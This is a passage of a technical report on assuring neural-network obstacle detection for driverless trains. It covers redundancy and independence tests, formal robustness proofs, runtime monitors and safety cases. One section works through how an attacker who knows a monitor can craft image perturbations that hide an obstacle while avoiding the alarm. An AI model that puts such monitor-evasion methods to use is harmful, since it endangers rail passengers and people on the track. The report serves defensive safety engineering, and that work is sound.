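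Training data can have the same effect. Two networks trained on the same pictures have the same gaps, even if their internal structures differ. A conventional channel is not trained in this way, but engineers may still use the same pictures to adjust its settings.

An attack designed for one network can also fool another, as the adversarial patches did with unfamiliar detectors. A conventional channel may resist a pattern designed to fool networks, which is a good reason to include one. However, the Bremen calculation doesn't account for attacks. The researchers only recommend looking for adversarial examples before the statistical tests, because finding them later could mean retraining the network and repeating the tests.

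### How the group tests for independence

The group's test compares the reasons for the channels' answers. For each image, an existing explanation method picks out the pixels essential to a channel's result. One channel might recognise a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. The tester runs both channels on the same sequence of images, marks the essential pixels in a grid for each channel, and applies a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two sets of observations are related. If the test finds a relationship, the developer has to retrain the network or change its structure.

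This test is useful for finding two channels that rely on the same detail, but it is weak evidence that their misses are independent. Two channels that rely on different details, such as the wheels and the grille, can still miss the same vehicle in haze because both details fade together. The test also assumes independence unless the data contradict it, so a small set of images makes it easier to pass.

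The test could also fail good channels. Two detectors that work properly will both rely on pixels inside the obstacle. When the obstacle is on the left of the image, both sets of pixels will be too, and the test may detect a harmless relationship. A tester could reduce this problem by measuring each pixel's position relative to the obstacle.

Counting shared misses is more direct. If two channels each miss 400 of 10,000 independent obstacle images, they would both miss about 16 of the same images by chance alone. In the haze example, they would both miss about 97. A tester can easily see that difference, and can examine the shared misses to find out what caused them.

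Measuring the whole system's failure rate by counting joint misses again requires a very large sample. With two events a day, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 1.2 joint misses per million events. Demonstrating this directly would take 2.5 million independent obstacle cases without a joint miss. The independence argument replaces that test, so it has to be about as convincing.

### Whether the next frame corrects the error

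A detector gets many chances to see the same obstacle, but real misses tend to persist from one frame to the next. If the detector missed 4% of frames independently, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about 10⁻¹⁴, and a project could ignore single misses. The table shows the effect of a miss in one frame raising the chance of a miss in the next. The second column covers ten frames, or 0.4 seconds at 25 frames per second. The third covers the 145 frames that the train in the earlier attack example takes to get from 900 to 690 m from a person.

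| Chance of another miss after a miss | Miss all of 10 frames | Miss all of 145 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁰³ |
| 90% | 1.6% | 1 in 100 million |
| 99% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 4% | 4% |

At long range, the higher values are plausible. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the image of a 1.7 m person grows from 3.8 to 4.9 pixels tall as the distance falls from 900 to 690 m, and on straight track it barely moves within the frame. The network therefore receives almost the same few pixels for nearly six seconds.

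Sensor noise changes with every frame, so a detector that misses an obstacle because of noise usually finds it in the next frame. A raindrop on the lens can stay in place for much longer. If it covers the point where the rails meet the horizon, it hides every distant obstacle on straight track. Fog can last for hours, and a printed pattern beside the track stays in view for the whole approach.

The Bremen model covers a single processing cycle, so it ignores the possibility that the detector will correct a miss in a later frame. This makes the failure estimate pessimistic for random misses but makes no difference for persistent ones, which later frames would not correct. The December report says that the model leaves out timing for simplicity, and assumes that the system can match results from the same cycle even if they reach the voter at different moments.

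A tester can avoid guessing how frames depend on each other by treating each full approach to an obstacle as one test. The detector passes if it reports the obstacle by the required distance, however many frames it missed before then. About 3,000 approaches without a failure then support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 per approach. The approaches need to differ in place, weather and obstacle, because results from repeated runs past the same dummy in the same conditions would depend on each other, as frames do.

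### Rare situations in which the detector always fails

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, object to judging a detector by its average performance, because statistics can hide rare situations in which it performs "consistently poorly". A proposed driverless light railway in Berlin prompted their work, which Siemens Mobility supports.

The objection is serious for a system that relies on redundancy. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a person crouching in the glare at the end of a tunnel, and every channel misses them every time, each channel's average miss rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, which few testers would notice. But all six channels fail together, so at two encounters a day the hazard rate is at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 800 times the limit. A random sample may also not include the situation at all, as happened with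 the rocks and trees in dark fog.

Hunter and colleagues propose a seven-step method called SACRED, meant for a railway that is still on the drawing board:

1. Turn the idea into a description of where and how the train will run.
2. List the hazards, both physical ones and those in the computer's picture of the world.
3. Check the list with the people who do the job now, for example by interviewing drivers and reading incident reports.
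4. Rank the hazards, and return to step 2 if new ones have come up.
5. Plan what the system should do when it fails to detect a serious hazard.
6. Compare the design with the technology available.
7. Write down the limits within which the train can run safely.

The paper is an introduction and reports no trial of the method. It leaves the distinction between physical and "digital" hazards, one of its main ideas, to later work. It also doesn't explain how to calculate a failure rate for the situations the method finds.

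Statisticians could respond by estimating the failure rate separately for each situation. Peleska and colleagues do something similar by assigning a probability to each class of misses. However, they then add these probabilities into one total, which hides rare classes unless the assessor asks for the full list. Their classes are also based on the network's behaviour, so they may not match situations a driver would recognise.

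For situations that people can describe, the hazard rate becomes

$$\text{HR} = \lambda \sum_i w_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of encounters in situation $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the miss rate of channel $j$ in that situation. The channels now have to be independent only within each situation, which is a much weaker assumption than independence overall. In the tunnel example, every $p_{ij}$ equals 1, and the danger shows up in the sum.

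This requires a larger test. The earlier example with three kinds each of weather, light and obstacle had 27 combinations, with 200 images of each. With no misses, 200 independent images support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1.5%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination takes about 81,000 images in total, or about 170,000 for 95% confidence that all 27 bounds hold at once.

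The formula also covers only situations that someone has thought of. The crouching person gets a separate row only if a driver, an incident report or an earlier failed test has brought the case to the tester's attention. SACRED's third step can help find more situations, and so can searches for weather and pixel changes that make a detector fail. When a search finds a new kind of miss, the tester can sample that situation and add a term for it to the sum.

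## Formal proof and checks while the train runs

Formal verification can sometimes show whether harmful pixel changes exist when a search has found none, by analysing all the permitted changes to an image at once. Where proof isn't feasible, a runtime monitor can check the network's input or output while the train is moving.

### What a robustness proof states

A robustness proof covers one network, one image and one set of changes. It might show that the network still reports the person in the image when no pixel changes by more than 2 brightness steps. To prove this, a verification tool assumes that some permitted change makes the network miss the person, then tries to derive a contradiction. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer.

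The tool works out how low the network's score can go. The following toy detector has two brightness values as inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2-0.5$$

The network reports an obstacle when its score $s$ is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.4), the neurons output 1.0 and 0.2, and $s$ is 0.3. Suppose each input can change by up to 0.1.

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper bound through each layer. Here $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5, so $h_1$ is at least 0.8 and $h_2$ is at most 0.4. These bounds give a lowest score of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't reach these bounds together, because $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1$ is 0.5 and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1$ is 0.7.

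Linear bound propagation avoids the problem by writing each neuron as a formula in the inputs. Neither neuron's sum drops below zero in this range, so the score equals $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)-0.5$, or $2x_2-0.5$. The lowest possible score is 0.1, which proves that the detector reports the obstacle for every input in this range.

If the inputs can change by 0.14, $x_1-x_2$ may drop below zero, where the second neuron switches off. No single linear formula then fits the neuron, so the tool uses a straight line that is never below its true output. The resulting bound on the score is −0.02, slightly too low for a proof. The tool then splits the problem into two cases, a method called branch and bound. The score is at least 0.02 with the neuron on and at least 0.22 with it off, so the proof succeeds.

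| Largest change | Lowest score from ranges | From linear bounds | After splitting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Not needed | Proof |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Proof |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | Counterexample |

In the last row, the input (0.6, 0.2) actually scores −0.1. Each neuron that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce more than a million. Tools therefore split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

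### What current tools can handle

An annual competition gives the best picture of these tools. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

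Many of these problems are much easier than obstacle detection. Nearly a third come from text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The 2025 competition also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to what a tool can prove.

The closest benchmark to obstacle detection uses a simplified version of the YOLO object detector with images of 52 × 52 pixels. A full-HD frame has 767 times as many pixels. If a railway team shrank its frames to that size, a person 300 m away would be less than one pixel tall. The team could instead crop its frames to a small area around the distant track, but the proof would then cover only a detector that works on such crops. The benchmark requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence,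 so a detector can pass even if it also reports objects that are not there.

Even on small images, proofs succeed much less often than ordinary tests. The table shows results from Ladner and colleagues for three classifiers trained to make proofs easier.

| Image collection | Largest change per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct under every permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
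| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels. The first row has the same limit as the example requirement for a train at 130 km/h. That requirement allowed a loss of 3 percentage points under attack, but the gap in this row is 17.5 points. The tool ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, so at least 10.9 points of the gap come from real counterexamples.

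The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a counterexample without valid evidence, and the winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. An assessor should ask for a second tool's result or for a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

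### What a pixel proof leaves out

Fog changes an image far more than these proofs cover. Suppose a person 150 m away differs from the background by 100 brightness levels in clear air. With a visibility of 300 m, the difference falls to 22, so either the person or the background must have changed by at least 39 levels. A proof for changes of up to 2 levels therefore does not cover the foggy image.

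Robustness to pixel changes is also a poor guide to robustness against other changes. In *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the company LatticeFlow, tested two traffic sign classifiers. One resisted every rotation tried on 99.5% of signs but small pixel changes on only 2.1%. The corresponding figures for the other were 97.6% and 53.5%. These figures come from tests rather than proofs, but the researchers warn that proofs about pixel changes can create a false sense of security.

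Some verification benchmarks cover more realistic changes, but only over tiny ranges. One tests whether an indoor object classifier's output stays the same when the camera turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The sideways blur in the example railway requirement was 0.14 degrees, about 560 times as much.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In one 2026 benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The tool then has to prove that a second network estimates the distance correctly, within a margin. A railway team could use fog density as an input. The proof would cover every density in the chosen range, but only for fog as the generator draws it, so the team would have to compare the images with real fog, as with a simulator.

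A proof starts from an image with a known correct answer, so it can't be applied to an unfamiliar object, such as a fallen tree on the line, until someone has collected a picture of it. A stable answer can also be wrong, because a network that misses a tree in the original picture may miss it in every slightly altered version too.

### The part of the system that KI-LOK could prove

Engineers can specify exactly when a train may pass a signal and prove that a program follows the rule. In *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb (KI-LOK)*, the Düsseldorf researchers Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) conclude that this is impossible for obstacle detection. They say that nobody can describe correct detection mathematically, and that it is hard to derive useful properties from a complex network. A robustness proof avoids the need for a mathematical description by using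 a human's answer for one picture.

The team therefore limited formal proof to the system around the network, including the decision to brake. They modelled a locomotive shunting through a small yard in B, a mathematical language that industry has used for over 25 years, including for railways. The model has three parts:

- **Environment:** the train's position, the signals, the switches and any obstacles.
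- **Perception:** the network's possible outputs, which may be correct, wrong or missing.
- **Control:** fixed rules that turn those outputs into a decision to drive or stop.

The main property says that correct perception keeps the train out of danger. In simplified form, it is

$$G\big(\text{forward} \Rightarrow Y(\text{decision} \wedge \text{correct perception})\big) \Rightarrow G(\text{no dangerous state})$$

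where $G$ means "always" and $Y$ means "in the previous step". The left side assumes that whenever the train moves forward, the controller has just decided to do so, having correctly recognised all signals, switches and obstacles and the course of the track. The right side promises that no dangerous state ever occurs.

A program called a model checker tests such a property by checking every state the system can reach. It confirmed the property for reduced versions of the model, such as one in which the controller already knows where the signals are, but the full model had too many states to check.

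The number of states grows quickly. A hypothetical yard with ten signals and five switches, each with two settings, and 20 possible train positions has 655,360 states. If the network's report on each signal and switch can be correct, wrong or missing, there are 9.4 trillion combinations. Checking a million per second would take 109 days, even with no obstacles included.

The proof can uncover faulty control rules, such as one that lets the train move before a switch has been set. It assumes correct perception, so it gives no protection when the network misses a person. To assure the network, the team relied on tests, robustness checks and monitoring.

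### A checker for shunting signs

One of these monitors uses conventional image processing to confirm or reject the network's output. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, built it for three German shunting signs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 mean the train may proceed. All three contain two half-circles and differ only in the angle of the half-circles.

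The network gives the checker a "certificate" containing the image, the reported sign and its box. The checker then follows these steps:

1. It cuts out the box, scales it to 206 × 206 pixels and converts it to greyscale.
2. It finds the outlines of shapes and discards those of the wrong size.
3. It fits a line through each remaining shape to measure its angle.
4. It looks for two shapes that do not overlap and have similar areas and angles.
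5. It accepts the sign if their angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

The checker is far simpler than the network, so engineers could in principle verify its program by ordinary railway methods. The researchers have not yet done so for their prototype. The checker takes about 0.7 milliseconds per sign, compared with 2 to 8 for the network.

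They tested it with three sizes of YOLOv8 on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs. They made the images by altering a few pictures of signs with noise, blur, scaling and brightness changes, then pasting them onto photographs taken from trains.

| Network | False detections, before → after | Correct detections, before → after | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 0.58 → 0.50 |
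| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 0.61 → 0.52 |
| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 0.52 → 0.47 |

The checker removed almost every false detection, but it also rejected 10% to 15% of the correct ones, which is a serious drawback if the sign means stop. Leuschel and colleagues say that later improvements kept this loss to a minimum. The test images all come from a few pictures of signs, so the results may not hold for dirty or damaged signs in a real yard.

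The checker may accept something that fits the rules but is not the reported sign, as happened with a few images. It may also reject a real sign, usually because the sign is too small or the network has drawn the box off-centre.

The published rules may make the second error more likely for stop signs. They compare the two angles by ratio, so shapes at 45 and 50 degrees count as similar, but shapes at 1 and 2 degrees do not. A stop sign's expected angle is 0, so a one-degree difference can be enough for rejection.

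Leuschel and colleagues see little promise in extending the method to other signs and objects. A person, for example, has no fixed shape that a few rules could describe. The team did use a similar check on a network that marks the track, measuring the angle of the curve to catch errors in direction.

For signs, the checker can prevent accidents by removing false reports that the train may proceed. For obstacles, however, the dangerous error is a miss, which produces no box to check, and the checker would create a miss if it wrongly rejected a detected person. A safer design would require the network to supply evidence that the track is clear, such as lidar points showing an unbroken surface between the rails. The checker would then stop the train whenever this evidence was missing.

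### The simulation with a map of the signals

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues connected the formal model to the real network and checker to see how the parts work together. At each step, the model selected a random video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. The network processed the image, the checker could accept or reject the result, and the model updated the controller. Then either the train moved or something in the yard changed, such as a signal.

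The team also added a safety shield, a set of rules that can override the controller. The shield was given the position of every signal. It ignored signals reported anywhere else and stopped the train if the network found no signal where there should be one. The team ran each combination 500 times and counted a run as safe if no dangerous situation occurred. Distance is in arbitrary units.

| Checker applied to | Safe runs without shield | Distance without shield | Safe runs with shield | Distance with shield |
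|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signs | 100% | 6.4 | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| All except stop signs | 100% | 6.1 | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| All signs | 63.2% | 221.2 | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without the shield or the checker, every run was safe because a false stop signal halted the train almost immediately. The shield ignored stop signals in impossible places, which let the train move. Adding the checker for all signs to the shield lowered the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

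Gruteser and colleagues traced the drop to signals that changed from proceed back to stop. The network detected the change, but the checker wrongly rejected the stop signal. The shield did not help because the network had already detected a signal there. Exempting stop signs from the checker brought the result back to 80.4%, which is within the margin of error of the result with the shield alone.

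Two monitors can therefore be less safe than one if the second removes correct warnings. Even the best useful combination ended in danger in 17% of runs, so this system was far from ready for service. The random images do not reproduce a real approach, in which the same error can persist from one frame to the next.

A map cannot show where people will be, so this shield cannot be applied directly to obstacles. It could still help measure visibility. If the map shows a mast 700 m ahead and the detector no longer finds it, the train could slow down. This check would detect fog, darkness or dirt on the lens, but not a printed pattern that hides only a person beside the mast.

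### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. One method trains a second network to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. If this network rebuilds a new image badly, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. Other methods record how the obstacle detector's internal units respond to training images, then flag new images that produce unusual responses.

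Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed a method called PROWL in the safe.trAIn project. PROWL looks for objects outside the operational design domain without needing labelled examples of them. It could help detect a fallen load or an unusual animal that the obstacle network has no class for.

Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger, though. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. A monitor that judges whole images could also overlook a distant obstacle. A person at 300 m covers about 30 pixels of a full-HD frame, or 0.0014%, so an error there barely changes an average over the whole image. A railway monitor should therefore concentrate on the track ahead.

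The network can also estimate its own uncertainty. One common method runs it several times with different internal units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. With 20 runs per image, a computer that could otherwise process 25 images a second would process just over one a second. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that current approximations are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems. They also report conflicting results across the field, including poor scores for several monitors that had done well in their original papers.

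### Looking for attacks and comparing sensors

Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool generic monitors and recommend specific protection. The evidence for such protection can be weak. For example, *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) describes a detector of attacked images for robots. The researchers show that an attack reduced a segmentation network's average IoU from 1.00 to 0.10, but they don't clearly report how many attacked images their detector caught. They also formed the detector's two outputs by copying part of a 100-class classifier, without explaining why those outputs should separate clean images from attacked ones. A railway should not rely on this detector without much better tests.

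Comparing sensors can catch errors that affect only one of them. If a printed pattern hides a person from the camera, lidar may still detect something on the track. The comparison also helps when there is a raindrop on the lens, but it helps less in fog that weakens both sensors. It works only within the range of both sensors. A train at 130 km/h needs 652 m to stop when braking at 1 m/s², so a lidar with a range of 400 m cannot reveal a camera miss early enough.

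Comparing sensors helps only if the train also reacts when just one of them reports an object. Ignoring such reports would discard correct warnings, as the checker did.

### Sensing that the train has hit something

A driverless train also needs a way to detect that it has run over something its obstacle detection missed. The Nuremberg U-Bahn uses a bracket just above the track that folds back when it hits an object. In *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026), Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues tested electronic sensors as an alternative. They fitted a freight wagon with 42 sensors and rolled it over 60 objects, including animal bones, roof tiles, birch sticks and pieces of steel, at 5, 10 and 15 km/h.

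Accelerometers worked best, especially those mounted on the wheelset bearings. A neural network distinguished these events from normal running, including travel over switches, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Two simpler methods with fixed thresholds reached 85.3% and 88.6%.

The test was small, and Herrmann and colleagues warn that the network may have adapted too closely to it. They held back 30% of the data for the final test, which would be about 18 of the 60 events. Even detecting all 18 would show only that the miss rate is below about 15%, at 95% confidence. The signals may also differ at higher speeds, and an object that the train pushes aside, which could be a person, may go unnoticed.

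Fog and printed patterns do not affect an accelerometer, but it detects an obstacle only after the train has hit it. Its signal can still trigger the brakes and a call for help. It could also help engineers improve the obstacle detector, because an impact with no earlier obstacle report is likely to be a missed detection they can examine.

The table compares what these monitors could contribute. Its entries are expectations based on how the methods work, not railway test results.

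| Monitor | Fog or blur | Unfamiliar object | Printed adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | May flag strong effects | Main purpose, but weaker for distant objects | Unreliable |
| Attack detector | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | May catch known types |
| Comparison between sensors | Helps if one sensor still works | Helps if one sensor detects any solid object | Helps if only the camera is fooled |
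| Driving-over detection | Only after impact | Only after impact | Only after impact |

### An attacker who knows the monitor

An attacker can include the monitor in the search for a harmful change. Instead of only increasing the detector's loss $L$, the attacker also tries to keep the monitor's alarm score $M$ low:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(D(x+\delta),\,y\big) - c\,M(x+\delta)$$

The number $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding the alarm.

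In the earlier attack example, changing each pixel of the image (0.60, 0.50, 0.40) by 0.015 made the three-pixel detector miss the obstacle. A monitor that raises an alarm when the first two pixels add up to less than 1.08 would catch this attack, because the first two pixels of the attacked image, (0.585, 0.485, 0.415), add up to 1.07. No other change within the 0.015 limit both hides the obstacle and avoids the alarm.

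The monitor makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. With a limit of 0.02, the attacker can leave the first pixel unchanged and use (0.60, 0.48, 0.42). The sum is exactly 1.08, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the detector misses the obstacle because its score is −0.002.

Real monitors have the same weakness. Sharawy and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to evade a detector can bypass many existing detection methods, citing a 2017 study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten of them. Besides running ordinary attacks, the tester should therefore attack the network and monitor together, with full knowledge of both.

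A monitor that uses another physical signal makes attacks harder. To hide a person from both camera and lidar, an attacker needs a pattern that works on brightness and reflected laser pulses at the same time. But the monitor also gives attackers a new target. Someone who only wants to disrupt the railway can put up a sheet that sets off the monitor and stops every approaching train, without fooling the obstacle detector.

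### The cost of a safe reaction

Stopping for every alarm can make a train useless, as the simulation showed. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point about cars that brake for every sensed object. The KOMPAS limit is one unnecessary emergency braking in 10,000 hours. To stay within it, a monitor that checks 25 frames a second and brakes after a single flagged frame could wrongly flag only about one frame in 900 million. Waiting for several flagged frames reduces false alarms but makes attacks easier, as it does for the obstacle detector itself.

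Even when a monitor meets the limit, most of the stops it causes will be unnecessary. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once every 5,000 hours and the detector misses 1% of these people, or one every 500,000 hours. Over the same period, the monitor may cause 50 unnecessary stops, or one every 10,000 hours. If it catches every miss in time, it prevents one collision for every 50 unnecessary stops, which may well be worthwhile. With a false alarm every 100 hours, there would be 5,000 unnecessary stops for each collision prevented, and staff may start to clear alarms without checking them properly.

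Slowing the train instead of stopping it can reduce the delay. If the monitor flags possible poor visibility, the train can slow to a speed from which it can stop within the remaining detection range. Slowing from 130 to 80 km/h for 10 km adds about three minutes, ignoring braking and acceleration time. A full stop can take longer, because an authorised person has to investigate before a GoA 4 train moves again. But slowing down is enough only if the detector still works at the shorter range. If the monitor warns that something may be hiding a person from the camera, the train has to stop unless another sensor can show that the track is clear.

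## Building the safety case, and the hazards it leaves open

A safety case connects test scores, failure rates, proofs and monitor trials in an argument that an assessor can check. Without that argument, the evidence does not establish that a train is safe. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim might be that the train detects obstacles safely enough on a particular line. Smaller goals branch off below it until each is specific enough for a test result or a document to support it.

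The goals in a safety case for ordinary software come largely from the specification. The safe.trAIn project had no full specification of what its neural networks should do, so its researchers organised their safety case around the known weaknesses of machine learning.

### From concerns to evidence

The researchers call these weaknesses AI safety concerns. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer and colleagues describe a method with four steps:

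1. List the concerns that matter for this train. Synthetic data, for example, is a concern only if the developers use it.
2. Split each concern into goals that are concrete enough to measure.
3. Set a verifiable requirement for each goal, meaning one with a yes-or-no answer.
4. Collect the evidence during development, and correct and retest whatever fails.

Some requirements are numerical, such as a limit on how much wrong labels may change the network's performance. Developers can measure this by training the same network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately damaged ones. Other requirements depend on judgement. For poor design choices, a certain number of independent experts might have to approve the developers' reasons.

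*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) matches 17 of the 22 concerns listed for the driverless regional train with existing methods and with the development phase that should supply the evidence.

| Phase | Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Badly specified ODD | Reviews of whether the ODD is complete and consistent |
| Data preparation | Biased, mislabelled, unrepresentative or badly divided data | Measures of data quality |
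| Training and verification | Over- or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analysis, explanation methods, robustness tests |
| Software integration | Integration faults | Established practice for safety software |
| System testing | Hardware problems, unsuitable operational data | Tests on the train's own computer, on test tracks and in shadow mode |
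| Throughout | Poor planning, documentation, data sources, data understanding or design choices; too little transparency | Reviews, records and a user manual |

In shadow mode, the detector runs on a train in normal service but has no control over it. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) places this step after tests of the network alone, the software in simulation and the software on its real hardware. The detector controls a train on a test run only after shadow mode. An independent assessor reviews the safety case before the train enters service, and data from operation are used for further training.

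The matching shows that a suitable method exists for each of the 17 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer do not publish the detector's scores or the limits it had to meet, so readers cannot tell whether it passed.

For one of its published results, the project team checked whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "person on the rails". According to Zeller, it had learned both, but with identical scores, which suggested that it was responding to something the two scenes have in common. A network that relies on the surroundings could do well on test images and still miss a person in an unusual place.

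### The track detector as an example

Schnitzer and colleagues work through the concern "lack of robustness" for the network that marks the track. They split it into three goals.

| Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks are irrelevant to this train | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve an argument for leaving them out | A document |
| The network is robust under the conditions in the ODD | Its score reaches a set threshold for each condition | Tests on perturbed images |
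| The network has no unknown weaknesses | Its score reaches a threshold on images from a search for new weaknesses | Tests on those images |

The conditions for the second goal are sensor noise, difficult lighting, bad weather, partly hidden views, geometric changes, and dirt, droplets or defects on the lens. Real images of all these are scarce, so the testers alter ordinary ones. If $D_i$ is the set of images for condition $i$, $P$ the network's score and $v_i$ the threshold, the requirement is

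$$P(D_i) \ge v_i \quad \text{for every condition } i$$

The score is the mean IoU. Schnitzer and colleagues give no values, so the ones below are invented.

| Condition | Threshold | First version | After retraining on foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Rain | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Fog | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The first version fails in fog. Retraining corrects this but lowers the score in rain below its threshold, so the developers have to repeat every test after each correction. They could instead keep the first version and exclude that density of fog from the ODD, but the train must then slow down or stop in such fog.

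### Whether existing robustness tests suffice

Zeller and Schnitzer count lack of robustness among the concerns that developers can already show are under control. For the robustness tests, they cite a general survey of research on the subject.

The perturbation search by Otte and colleagues, from the same project, gives reason for doubt. It lowered a track network's average IoU by 0.65 on night and tunnel scenes, even though the team had limited each parameter to values that reduced performance by only about 1% when changed alone. The team had also excluded effects such as histogram equalisation, which changes contrast drastically, because such effects would have made the search too easy.

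A developer could test rain, blur and noise separately, meet every threshold and still miss these failures. Averaging over the whole dataset would also hide them. The night and tunnel cluster has 309 of the 8,500 images, so a drop of 0.65 there lowers the overall average by only 0.024.

The search for unknown weaknesses could reveal such combinations, but its requirement sets a threshold without specifying the type of search or the number of attempts. The threshold means little without those details, because a search selects the most damaging changes and the score falls the longer it runs. For example, a network might stay above a threshold of 0.70 after 100 attempts and drop below it after 5,000.

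The robustness evidence also depends on whether synthetic data represents reality well enough. Altered images are synthetic data, and safe.trAIn could not show that its synthetic data met this condition. Existing methods, such as Otte's search, can therefore measure robustness against a stated set of image changes, but claiming that they are enough to close the robustness concern goes too far.

### Who sets the threshold

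In this method, a team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts sets the thresholds, and should consider how likely and serious each condition is. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed limit for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

safe.trAIn allows the obstacle detector as a whole to fail in at most 1% of the cases in which the train needs it. Zeller bases this limit on the aim of matching a driver's overall performance, on a German study of acceptable risk called ATO-Risk, and on further analysis. If a train meets a person on the track once every 5,000 hours and every miss is fatal, a 1% miss rate would cause 2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. That is 20 times the European design target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents with one death, so justifying the 1% limit requires the comparison with drivers.

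That comparison is unsettled. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) find that the safety targets researchers have proposed partly conflict. A simple assumption of one human error in 1,000 hours leads to strict targets. Accident records, which show that drivers prevent a low share of collisions, would support much looser ones. Direct risk calculations have produced levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The driver measurements released by Tagiew and Balaji do not resolve the conflict, because they include no miss rate.

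The published method also doesn't convert the 1% into a minimum IoU for the track detector. A team could set a failure limit for the detector by dividing up the permitted failures. Suppose it allows track errors to cause a quarter of them, or 0.25% of encounters. If 80% of encounters happen in clear conditions and the track network fails in 0.1% of those, it can fail in at most 0.85% of encounters in poor conditions. A failure here means the network misses the stretch of track where the obstacle is. Testers would count these failures over whole approaches. To support the 0.85% limit at 95% confidence, they would need about 350 independent approaches in poor conditions with no failures. An average IoU cannot replace this count because it gives distant track so little weight.

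### How the assessors judged the example

The consortium included three German inspection companies, TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD. TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland reviewed an example safety case, which the project had largely limited to questions about AI.

According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the approach seems suitable in principle, but developers must carry it out more completely and thoroughly in many places. The project mainly lacked proof that the safety measures work as well as the developers claimed. The result had not reached the maturity expected of conventional software. The project also had not examined whether the training tools were fit for safety work. An error in such a tool can cause a fault in the network that is harder to find than a programming mistake.

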